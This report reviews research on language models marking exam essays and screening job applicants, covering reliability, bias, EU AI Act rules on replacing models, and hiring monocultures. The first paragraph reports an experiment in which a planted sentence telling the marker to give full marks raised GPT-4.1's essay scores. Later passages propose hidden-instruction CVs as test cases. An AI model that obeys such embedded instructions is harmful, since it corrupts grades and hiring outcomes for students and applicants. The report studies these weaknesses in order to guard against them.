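Two smaller experiments revealed failures that a comparison with past human marks would miss. In one, the researchers added a sentence to 100 ninth-grade essays that told the marker to award the maximum score. GPT-4.1 gave these essays 6.4 points more on average, and every essay gained at least 2 points. Old exam essays contain no such sentences, because students had no reason to write them for a human marker. The researchers' prompt had no protection against such instructions, and a better prompt or a human reader would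 probably stop crude attempts.

In the other experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam and then marked them. It gave full marks to 19 and took one point off the other, while its average mark for the students' essays was 18.2. Karjus and colleagues take this as a sign of how well models can write to the official criteria. But no human marked the 20 essays, so the model may just favour its own style. An exam board could check this by having its usual markers grade them. If the model does favour its own style, students who learned to write like a chatbot would gain an advantage that no test on older essays could reveal.

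All five models are now old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current ones. The researchers' advice on human involvement is less likely to become outdated. They want people to write the criteria, choose the model by testing it on essays that experts have marked, and decide the final grades. They propose two arrangements. In the first, a machine replaces one of the two markers and a human moderator settles large differences. In the second, the machine marks first and people concentrate on borderline or disputed cases. The first costs more but is safer, because a person reads every essay, including those the machine marks wrongly with high confidence.

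### Detailed instructions and separate criteria

Kucia and colleagues tested whether five open models marked essays better when given the full marking guide. They used nearly 40,000 essays and two versions of the prompt. One named only the criteria and the scale, and the other included the full descriptions of each level.

The full guide helped when the model gave one overall mark. For the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, it raised kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 and the share of identical marks from 17% to 47%. But when the model marked essays by English learners on six criteria, the full guide reduced its average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. The Estonian team avoided that risk by asking about one criterion at a time.

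The models were usually too strict, unlike GPT-4.1 in Estonia. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B marked the learners' grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, but the cohesion of their essays only 0.1 points too low. Human markers may forgive a learner's grammatical errors if the meaning is clear. The prompt didn't tell the model who the students were, so it may have applied the standard for native speakers.

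The models also gave marks that were closer together than those humans gave, which lowers the best students' marks and raises the weakest students'. This may not show up in an average either, because the two errors cancel out.

It takes few essays to detect a large, uniform bias. In most configurations with the learners' essays, the bias was statistically significant after five essays. For the best configuration on overall marks, whose bias was only 0.05 points, it took 515 essays from one part of the collection and 1,460 from the other. These numbers are somewhat too low, because the researchers enlarged the sample in steps and stopped at the first significant result, which makes a chance finding more likely. But a board that marks even 100 essays by hand will notice if the machine is a full point too strict.

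Kucia and colleagues suggest measuring such a bias on a small sample and correcting the marks by that amount. This works if the bias is the same for everyone. Suppose a model marks English learners two points too low and native speakers correctly, and each group is half the class. Adding the average error of one point to every mark still leaves the learners' marks one point too low and makes the native speakers' marks one point too high.

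Good overall agreement also doesn't show that a model applies each criterion separately. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 small open models and found directions in their activations that corresponded to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. But when an essay had damaged grammar, shifting a model's activations along the grammar direction changed the mark hardly more than shifting them along the vocabulary direction. These models weren't trained to follow instructions, so commercial markers may behave differently. Human markers also let a good impression on one criterion affect their marks on others. If an exam reports a separate grammar mark, an assessor can test it by adding grammatical errors to good essays and checking which marks fall.

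### Repeated runs and several models

Like a human examiner, a language model may give the same script a different mark the second time. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each mark 996 short science answers three times. Each mark was the average of the scores on five criteria, on a scale from 0 to 4.

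Reliability was excellent by the usual statistic, between 0.98 and 0.99 for the average of three runs. But GPT gave an answer exactly the same mark in two runs only 36% of the time, and DeepSeek 72%. Reliability can be high even when marks change because the statistic compares the variation between runs with the much larger differences between good and bad answers. Most of the changes were small, about 0.24 points on average for GPT, but they matter to a student near the pass mark.

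Small differences in strictness matter there too, so each model needs its own pass mark. Qianwen's average mark was only 0.17 points below GPT's, but when Zhao and Li counted marks of 3 or more as correct, Qianwen rejected 125 of the 250 answers officially labelled correct in the dataset, while GPT rejected 77.

A panel of several models marking answers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. All three models misjudged the same 89 answers. If their mistakes were independent, their individual error rates would lead to about four shared errors. Some of the 89 answers may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and human markers might misjudge them too. Even so, an exam board shouldn't treat agreement among three models as three independent opinions.

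*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that human markers added something that further models did not. The study used writing tasks from the Advanced Placement exam in Chinese, which lets American school students earn college credit. Thirty college students wrote 120 texts, half stories based on pictures and half replies to emails. Two experienced human markers and seven language models scored every text.

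The researchers estimated how much of the variation in students' average marks reflects real differences between students. With two tasks of each type and two markers, the figure was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. On emails alone, it was 0.72 for humans and 0.51 for models, perhaps because judging a suitable reply requires more sense of social context. One human and two models were more reliable than three models. For emails, one human and one model were more reliable than one human and two models, because the second model reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third.

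The exact figures are uncertain because the study covered only 30 students and used models from 2025 or earlier. Each of the seven machine markers was a different model, so the study measures how well models agree with one another, not how consistently a single model marks. Even so, an exam board that tested only stories would have overestimated how well the models mark emails.

### The 2025 scoring error in Massachusetts

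In summer 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state test didn't match their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

The state's education department (DESE) then found wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.2%), according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an article on Boston.com. The errors affected 145 school districts. The article gives an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. DESE blamed a temporary technical issue, and the testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored. DESE said the problem was resolved in early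 August, before families normally receive the full reports.

The system behind this error was probably not a general language model, although news reports called it an AI error. Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes a scoring engine trained on thousands of human-marked essays and tested on more before use. Rhode Island runs a sister test with the same contractor, and its engine was Project Essay Grade, a purpose-built essay scorer whose first version dates from the 1960s, according to the state education department's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*. Massachusetts very likely used the same engine, though the Rhode Island report doesn't prove it. Although the case is therefore not evidence of how well language models mark essays, it shows how a fault can get past the checks around an automated marker, and those checks would be much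 the same for a language model.

A test before use could not have found a temporary fault that arose later. The check during scoring, in which people also marked 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8, should have had a better chance of finding it. DESE doesn't appear to have explained why that check wasn't enough, but there are several plausible reasons.

If the 10% was a random sample, about 140 of its 75,000 essays would have had faulty scores. Suppose human and machine normally disagree on 30% of essays, usually by a point. Adding 140 disagreements to the usual 22,500 would barely change the agreement rate. To find the fault, someone would have had to check the essays with the largest gaps between human and machine scores, where a 0 against a 6 stands out.

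However, the 10% may not have been a random sample. In Rhode Island, human markers got the 10% of essays on which the engine was least confident. This is a sensible way to use scarce markers, but it misses essays that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence. The fault may also have occurred after the human markers had finished, or only in batches they hardly sampled.

If a person had also marked every essay, as Massachusetts already requires in grade 10, the human and software scores for the Lowell essay would have differed by six points. Sending a person only the essays of normal length that the software scored zero might also have caught the error, with far less human marking.

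Instead, the state relied on schools. It sends them preliminary results and gives them time to report errors. According to Boston.com, the teacher reported the problem in mid-July, during this period, but the official schedule from Massachusetts DESE set the reporting window at 6 to 11 August and ruled out late reports. The state kept the procedure in 2026, but it had worked because one teacher knew what their students could write and took the trouble to complain.

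### Complaints and random re-marking

Rescoring requests in Texas show how hard it is to judge a marking system from complaints. Schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 reading-test answers in spring 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before, and more than 13,300 scores went up. Computers had originally marked 58% of those and people 42%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Texas Tribune. The state says its engine, like the one in Massachusetts, is not generative AI.

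The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that computers mark roughly three-quarters of the written answers in Texas. Human markers therefore account for a larger share of the raised scores than of the answers marked. This doesn't show that they are less accurate than the engine, because the state sends them the answers the engine scores with low confidence, and schools choose which scores to challenge.

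Complaints also reveal only scores that are too low, because no school will ask the state to rescore a student who did suspiciously well. Complaints would therefore never expose a hidden instruction that adds six points.

Random re-marking finds errors in both directions and gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are. The markers must not see the machine's score, because it may influence theirs. For a fault as rare as the one in Massachusetts, a random sample of about 1,600 essays has a 95% chance of including at least one affected essay. If all 1,400 faulty scores had come from a single batch of 10,000 essays, about 20 essays from that batch would have given the same chance. Drawing a few essays from every batch, school type and essay topic is therefore better than drawing the same total number from the whole pile. A 10% sample would still miss about nine in ten of the affected students,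 so after detecting a fault, the board must find and re-mark the remaining affected essays.

An agreement study before use remains the best way to find out whether a model is too strict, ignores the marking guide or can't judge twelfth-grade work. The study can also include unusual essays, such as ones written as dialogues, containing hidden instructions or produced by chatbots. Re-marking during the exam has to catch problems that the board didn't think of or that didn't exist at the time of the study, including technical faults and new habits among students.

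The need for it is growing as human marking declines. New Jersey has moved away from having both a person and a machine read each piece of writing, according to Government Technology. Center for Assessment (2026), an American testing consultancy, reports that large language models now supplement older scoring engines in large-scale tests. Testing organisations at least know that a changed engine needs new evidence. When ACT developed a new version of its essay scorer in 2025, it repeated the validation studies it had done for the old one (ACT, 2026).

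## Replacing the model inside an approved hiring tool

Testing organisations expect to repeat their validation studies when they change a scoring engine. Vendors of hiring tools face the same need to revalidate whenever they move to a newer language model, and the EU AI Act may then require a new conformity assessment.

CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a fixed competency profile. Later, the vendor replaces the general model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. The retailer's recruiters may not notice, because the tool's name, prompt and purpose can stay the same.

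### When a new model counts as a substantial modification

The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* has two conditions: the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose. If both hold, paragraph 4 of the Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment, even if the current customer keeps using the system.

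The retailer's tool still ranks applicants for shop jobs, so its purpose hasn't changed. Whether the new model affects compliance depends on how broadly one reads "affects". CERRE counts changes that make a system meet the requirements to a different degree, such as retraining that shifts accuracy between groups of people. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is even broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example, so a new model can surely qualify too.

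EU guidance on product rules treats software updates as maintenance if they leave compliance unaffected, and the vendor might argue that the new model qualifies because it is more accurate. But the vendor can't know that nothing got worse until it has tested the new model for accuracy, bias and robustness, which is most of the work of a new assessment.

Sometimes the model's supplier makes the change, updating the model but keeping its name. The definition isn't limited to changes made by the vendor, so this could also be a substantial modification, possibly without the vendor's knowledge. CERRE finds that the Act provides little guidance on how companies along the chain should notify one another. The written agreement with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires is the obvious place for a notice clause.

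According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, tools already in use when the rules start to apply need no assessment while their design stays the same, but any significant design change makes them subject to all the duties. A tool launched in 2026 might therefore get its first conformity assessment only when a supplier retires the model it runs on. Until then, the vendor has a reason to keep even a poor model.

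### What a vendor can declare in advance

The general definition of a substantial modification excludes any change that the provider planned in the first assessment, so a vendor that planned to replace the model can rely on it. Article 43(4) also expressly excludes planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the technical documentation describes them. That rule doesn't fit a model swap well, because the vendor is replacing a part and the tool isn't adapting by itself.

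It is unclear how specific the plan must be. If the documentation only had to say that the vendor may replace the language model with later versions, no swap would ever need a new assessment. For learning systems, Recital 128 requires the provider to have both announced and assessed the changes. By that standard, a vendor that has tested its tool with three existing models can switch among them later. It can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so at most it can decide in advance which tests a successor must pass.

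CERRE therefore calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. A vendor that covers one model and one type of job has little to test at first, but almost every later change will be unforeseen. Covering three models and five types of job means testing 15 combinations. At 200 pairs of CVs per combination, that is 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 runs if the tool rates each CV separately. The vendor can then switch between those models overnight, and the retailer can use the tool to hire drivers, without a new assessment.

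The breadth of the vendor's assessment also affects who must assess a changed tool. If the vendor assessed the tool only for shop jobs and the retailer extends it to other roles, the retailer may become the provider of a new system. CERRE's other borderline cases include retraining on the latest twelve months of applications and lowering the shortlist cut-off through a vendor-supplied settings page. A vendor that offers such a setting could reasonably test the tool across the setting's whole range.

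How the law classifies the change has a limited effect on the vendor's workload. Hiring tools go through internal control, so the vendor reviews its own work, and the EU guidance lets it keep tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect. Instructions for recruiters and the logging system may carry over. Most of the extra work is testing the new model, which a responsible vendor would do anyway.

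### Fourteen models and the same applications

The best evidence that replacing a model can change a tool's bias comes from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which found the reversal between older and newer models described earlier. The researchers created 24,024 pairs of applicants, four for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Fourteen models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026, decided whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. Every model received the same prompt, ran with randomness set to the minimum and gave a one-word answer.

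The design copies a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Applications with white names received 1.6 percentage points more callbacks, which is the human baseline.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after correcting for the number of models tested), and the other four showed no clear difference. The four models from 2026 favoured Black names by 0.14 to 1.60 points.

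A second test with 48,048 pairs compared men and women. The table shows the race and gender gaps for three model families, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White applicants or men. The share advanced comes from the race test.

| Model | Applicants advanced | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
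| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |

The reversal between generations is good evidence that a vendor can't guess how replacing a model will change the results, but it is weak evidence of a general trend because it depends on a single old model. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B both came out in July 2024, yet one gap is five times the other. Some changes are improvements. The impact ratio for men was about 0.79 with Claude 3 Haiku, just under the four-fifths threshold, and 0.99 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

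The changes in the pass rate are much larger than the changes in bias. With the same prompt and the same 2,000 applications, a customer would have received about 1,820 applications from GPT-3.5-turbo and 960 from GPT-4o mini. These pass rates also make the comparison with human recruiters rather imprecise. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is wider than the recruiters' in percentage points, but the model advanced nearly everyone, so its impact ratio was about 0.98.

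Small average gaps can also hide many decisions that depend on the name. GPT-5.4 mini decided differently for the two applicants in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its differing decisions favoured each group about equally often, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of the differences may be random variation between calls, since the audit doesn't report sending identical applications twice.

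The open model GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same method of building the applicants. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Something in the set-up may have changed between the two tests, in which case even the same model needed to be checked again.

The prompt gave only the employer, job title, location and date, with no job description or company text, so it resembles the plain test in which Karvonen and Marks found almost no racial gap. The gaps in a real tool could be larger or smaller.

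The retailer's vendor has test results for the tool with the old model. These apply to the new tool only if the two models make much the same decisions. The cut-off may also need to change, since the right one varied between the models Roy and colleagues tested.

A small retest isn't enough either. The vendor would need to test each model on about 1,000 pairs of applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in racial bias as large as the one between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. With 300 pairs, it would miss the shift more than half the time.

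### Is it still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that anyone applying the AI Act has to decide whether an updated system is still the same system, because it keeps its assessment only if it is. The paper treats this as a version of an old philosophical puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one.

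His main example is a hospital tool that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the tool nightly for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to older patients and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment.

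On Ferrario's account, a system remains the same, even if its parts change, as long as it has the same function, must meet the same requirements and meets them to the same level. A vendor could therefore replace the entire model without creating a new system, but could create one by changing the prompt. Because a tiny drop in one score shouldn't trigger a reassessment, he suggests combining the scores for accuracy, safety, fairness and so on into a few broad levels and reassessing when the system moves from one level to another.

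This suits the Act better than a comparison of parts would, but in hiring, a combined score lets better accuracy make up for more bias. An employer can't excuse sex discrimination by pointing to the tool's accuracy. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify their weights, which would at least expose the trade-off, but separate minimum standards for accuracy and bias would prevent it.

The other weakness is that two models can be equally accurate but make errors on different applicants. If each makes the right decision for 90% of applicants and their errors never overlap, replacing one with the other changes the result for 20% of applicants while the tool's score stays the same.

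Ferrario also asks when two systems in use at the same time count as the same, and he finds no test in the Act that settles this for hiring tools. Suppose the vendor introduces the new model gradually, so that half its customers still have the old one. If a customer with the new model discovers a fault, the vendor and the authorities must decide whether a correction should apply to every customer. They can't tell from the product name which customers ran the faulty configuration, but they could if the model version, prompt and settings were recorded with every decision.

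### Keeping the old model

The simplest remedy is to keep the same model. Many suppliers offer dated versions of their models, and a vendor can specify one of these instead of a name that always points to the latest. The tests then remain relevant for longer, and the vendor chooses when to change. To detect an unannounced change, the vendor can run the same 50 CVs every morning. If an update altered one rating in ten, the chance that all 50 would stay the same is about 0.5%. The vendor must first measure how much the ratings vary when the model hasn't changed.

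Fixing the model version works only until the supplier retires that version. If the supplier gives two months' notice, for example, the vendor has that long to choose a successor, test it, adjust the prompt and the cut-off, and complete any new assessment. A large vendor might negotiate a longer period, but the wholesaler from the earlier sections probably couldn't.

An open model avoids this problem because the vendor can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. But an unchanged model also keeps its faults, so an employer that stayed with Claude 3 Haiku would have kept a tool that strongly favoured women. Old models may also be easier to manipulate with hidden instructions, and the Act requires risk management for as long as the tool is in service.

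A copy of the old model is still useful after a swap. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend keeping the base version of a customised model so that people can test whether a harmful output came from the original or from the customisation. Similarly, if a rejected applicant complains, a vendor can run the application through both the old and new models to see whether the replacement changed the outcome.

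### Re-running stored tests

In regression testing, software developers run their whole collection of tests after every change. For a hiring tool, the collection might include pairs of CVs in which one candidate is known to be better, pairs that differ only in the candidate's name, CVs with hidden instructions, and some badly formatted files. Once somebody has prepared and checked the cases, running them on a new model takes little time or money.

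The vendor has to decide what counts as a pass. Requiring the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions would preserve the old one's mistakes and flag improvements as faults. A known right answer or a fixed limit on bias is a better standard. When checking bias, the vendor should also compare each version with the first one assessed. If five updates each widen a gap by half a point, none looks serious by itself, but together they widen it by 2.5 points. CERRE suggests a periodic check for such accumulation, though it warns about the extra burden.

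A bigger problem is that people write regression tests for faults they already know about, and a new model may bring others. It might refuse to answer when a CV mentions a disability, or give ratings as fractions that the surrounding program can't read. If the stored CVs contain no such case, or the old model never gave that kind of answer, nobody will have written a test for it. The results can also be too optimistic if the vendor keeps adjusting the prompt until the new model passes, or if the stored CVs were in the model's training data. Keeping some cases back for a final test helps with both problems.

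To look for new faults, the vendor can run the new model on last month's applications and compare its decisions with the old model's logged decisions. Suppose the two models disagree on 200 of 2,000 applicants. Recruiters read those 200 CVs without knowing which model made which decision. If they often side with the old model when the applicant has a foreign vocational certificate, the vendor has found a fault that nobody thought to test for. This should be standard practice, although it misses cases that both models get wrong and takes perhaps two days of a recruiter's time.

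Using past applications also avoids a legal difficulty. Companies often try out an update by sending it some live traffic. CERRE points out that this may count as deploying the modified system, which could require a new assessment first. If it counts instead as testing in real-world conditions, the Act requires a testing plan, registration and the applicants' informed consent.

### A change plan agreed in advance

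The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal method for medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a new device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

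A change plan written in advance works well for a change such as retraining a scan reader on images from more hospitals, because the manufacturer knows what will change and which errors to look for. A vendor planning to replace a language model can name the tests and thresholds, but it can't describe a successor that doesn't exist yet or assess its particular risks. The plan then amounts to a promise to run regression tests, so it misses faults that are new in the successor.

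The FDA also reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act's internal control, the vendor of a hiring tool would write the plan, approve it and later decide whether a new model had passed. Ferrario doubts that any provider could anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI, and warns that vague rules may encourage companies to avoid reassessment. A company could easily do so by setting low thresholds in its plan.

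A plan for one product can also miss the effects on another. In CERRE's hospital example, such a plan covers an update to the risk rating, even though that update may disrupt the ward alarms.

Still, a vendor should write such a plan, because doing so makes it choose the thresholds before it knows how the successor performs. The plan should also cover what happens if the successor fails and the supplier switches off the old model anyway. The vendor could keep a second assessed model ready, or the retailer's recruiters could read the applications themselves until a replacement passes. Without a fallback, the vendor will be under pressure to accept whatever the new model scores as the old model's retirement date approaches.

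## Many employers screening with the same model

A vendor that retests its tool after every model change learns only about its own tool. Some failures appear only across several employers' systems or develop over many decisions, and even a careful provider's documentation won't include them.

Suppose 1,024 people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one person gets no interview. If all ten use the same ranking from one model, they all reject the same 512 people. Each employer rejects 512 applicants in both cases, and its accuracy and impact ratios can also be the same.

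Researchers call many employers' reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the bad result everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs. He learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

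### What applicants and employers lose

Creel and Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that excluding people across many employers in this way is wrong even if they have no race, sex or other group in common. An employer that rejects CVs for an arbitrary reason, such as their layout, does limited damage if other employers don't do the same. But an algorithm that applies the same criterion everywhere can shut a person out of a whole line of work, which an impact ratio wouldn't reveal.

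Employers can also lose when they share an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that hire one person each, in random order. In a simple example, one candidate is much stronger than the rest. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, and an algorithm available to both firms ranks her first 80% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her too low for either firm to hire her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

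| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each firm's chance drops from 42% to 40%, because the second firm no longer catches the first one's mistake. So a tool can make hiring worse overall even though any assessment would show that it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

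Later theory suggests the loss is often tolerable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms do much better when they plan for rivals pursuing the same candidates than when they simply follow the algorithm.

### How often everyone rejects the same person

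The largest measurement, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), concerns purpose-built classifiers. It analysed about 4 million applications to 156 employers, drawn from four years of records at the vendor pymetrics. Pymetrics has applicants play online games that measure traits such as their appetite for risk. It trained its models on data from each client's staff, but it used much the same games for every job and kept an applicant's results for 330 days.

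Two other studies cover language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other candidate.

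The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the average rejection rate in each study.

| Study | Setting | Rejected everywhere | If decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | 4 applications | 10% | 3% |
| Bommasani and colleagues | 10 applications | 4% | 0.02% |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 employers | about 20% | 0.3% |
| Bone and colleagues | 9 or more of 10 models | 17.3% | 1% |

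Independence is too strict a baseline, though, because competent employers should agree about weak candidates. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants overall, but ten employers that share no tool would unanimously reject about 5% of applicants, more than 50 times the figure in the first example.

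Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how much of the excess is harmless in this way. They compare their result with the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections across 108 companies were close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the economists made their fictitious applicants about equally qualified, so there were few differences in quality for the companies to agree on.

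The study by Bone and colleagues, which tested each model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions, partly separates good agreement from bad. That training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, apparently mainly because the models gave more weight to skills, degrees and past job titles, as an employer would want. But it also made the models choose older candidates less often, by 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten shifted that way. After training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates aged 45 or over and 14.5% for those aged 35 or under.

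Buying from different suppliers may help less than expected. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

A simulation with the pymetrics models is more encouraging. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. Real applicants apply for far fewer jobs, however. When the simulated applicants applied only for jobs related to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

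### Is a shared model worse than many recruiters?

Hedden and Raghavan object that the ten-employer example assumes a fixed pass mark. If ten firms have one vacancy each, ten people get jobs whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere takes the next person on the list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. The shared ranking changes who gets the jobs but not how many people are hired. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) even finds that applicants are better off on average under a shared algorithm, because the people at the top of the list get several offers and can choose the employer they like best.

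This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it doesn't help the person the model misjudges. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will rank people differently as they gain experience and qualifications. That is true of most applicants, but if a model misreads a Polish vocational certificate, its holder will have the same certificate next year and will meet the same error at every firm that uses the model.

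Human recruiters share biases too, but unevenly. Bone and colleagues report that Kline, Rose and Walters found that discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between companies, so an applicant could hope that the next company would be fairer. Language models from different developers, however, tend to be biased in the same direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found this pattern across 177 occupations.

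Employers also write different prompts and look for different things, which should make their decisions less alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more similar outcomes. Its results for shared general models were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Kim and colleagues gave every simulated employer the same job description, and Bone and colleagues used the same workflow for every model, so both may overstate the overlap in real hiring. But pymetrics tailored its models to each client, and they still rejected the same people unusually often.

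The strongest argument for a common model is that its developer can correct a fault once for every employer. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination should be easier to detect when all outcomes follow from one ranking than when outcomes follow from dozens. But somebody has to look for the fault first, and a faulty update would spread to every employer as quickly as a correction.

### Models that prefer their own writing

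A screener's decisions can also depend on which software the applicants use. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written CVs from before chatbots became common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each CV from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the CV, and picked the stronger.

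After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models favoured their own summaries over the human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Such adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the pairs. The three models tested this way still chose their own summaries when the human readers preferred the person's.

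Comparisons between models gave weaker and less consistent results. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% after the adjustment, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. With human judgements as the standard, none of these preferences was statistically significant. Much of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a general bias towards AI-written prose.

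To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates with two CVs each, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten CVs. CVs with the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. An applicant who writes without a chatbot would face this disadvantage at every employer that screens this way.

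Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two very small models cut the bias to 30%, but replacing the two small models with coin tosses would already cut it to 41%. Random votes would also make the panel worse at recognising good candidates.

The models in the study are old, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. A provider can test for the effect before release by having several chatbots rewrite the same CVs. Testing with old CVs from the employer's files won't reveal it if people wrote all of them.

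### Preferences learned from earlier hires

A model with access to its past decisions can develop a bias it didn't start with. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models played a hiring game. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job opening and one applicant from each of four invented villages, chose an applicant and was told whether the hire had succeeded. In the basic version, every applicant had a 90% chance of success, whatever their village or the job.

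The models nevertheless began to reserve certain kinds of job for certain villages, more so than human players did, and newer and larger models did this more than older and smaller ones. This happens because a first lawyer from Tufa who does well gives the model a reason to choose Tufa again for similar work. The model then gets no evidence that applicants from Aima, Reku and Weki would have done just as well.

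Giving the models only a village name exaggerates the problem. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced how much most models sorted people by ethnic group, though the reduction was smaller for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini. The finding could apply to an assistant that keeps notes on which hires worked out, but not to the wholesaler's original tool, which rates every CV in a separate request and keeps no record of earlier ones.

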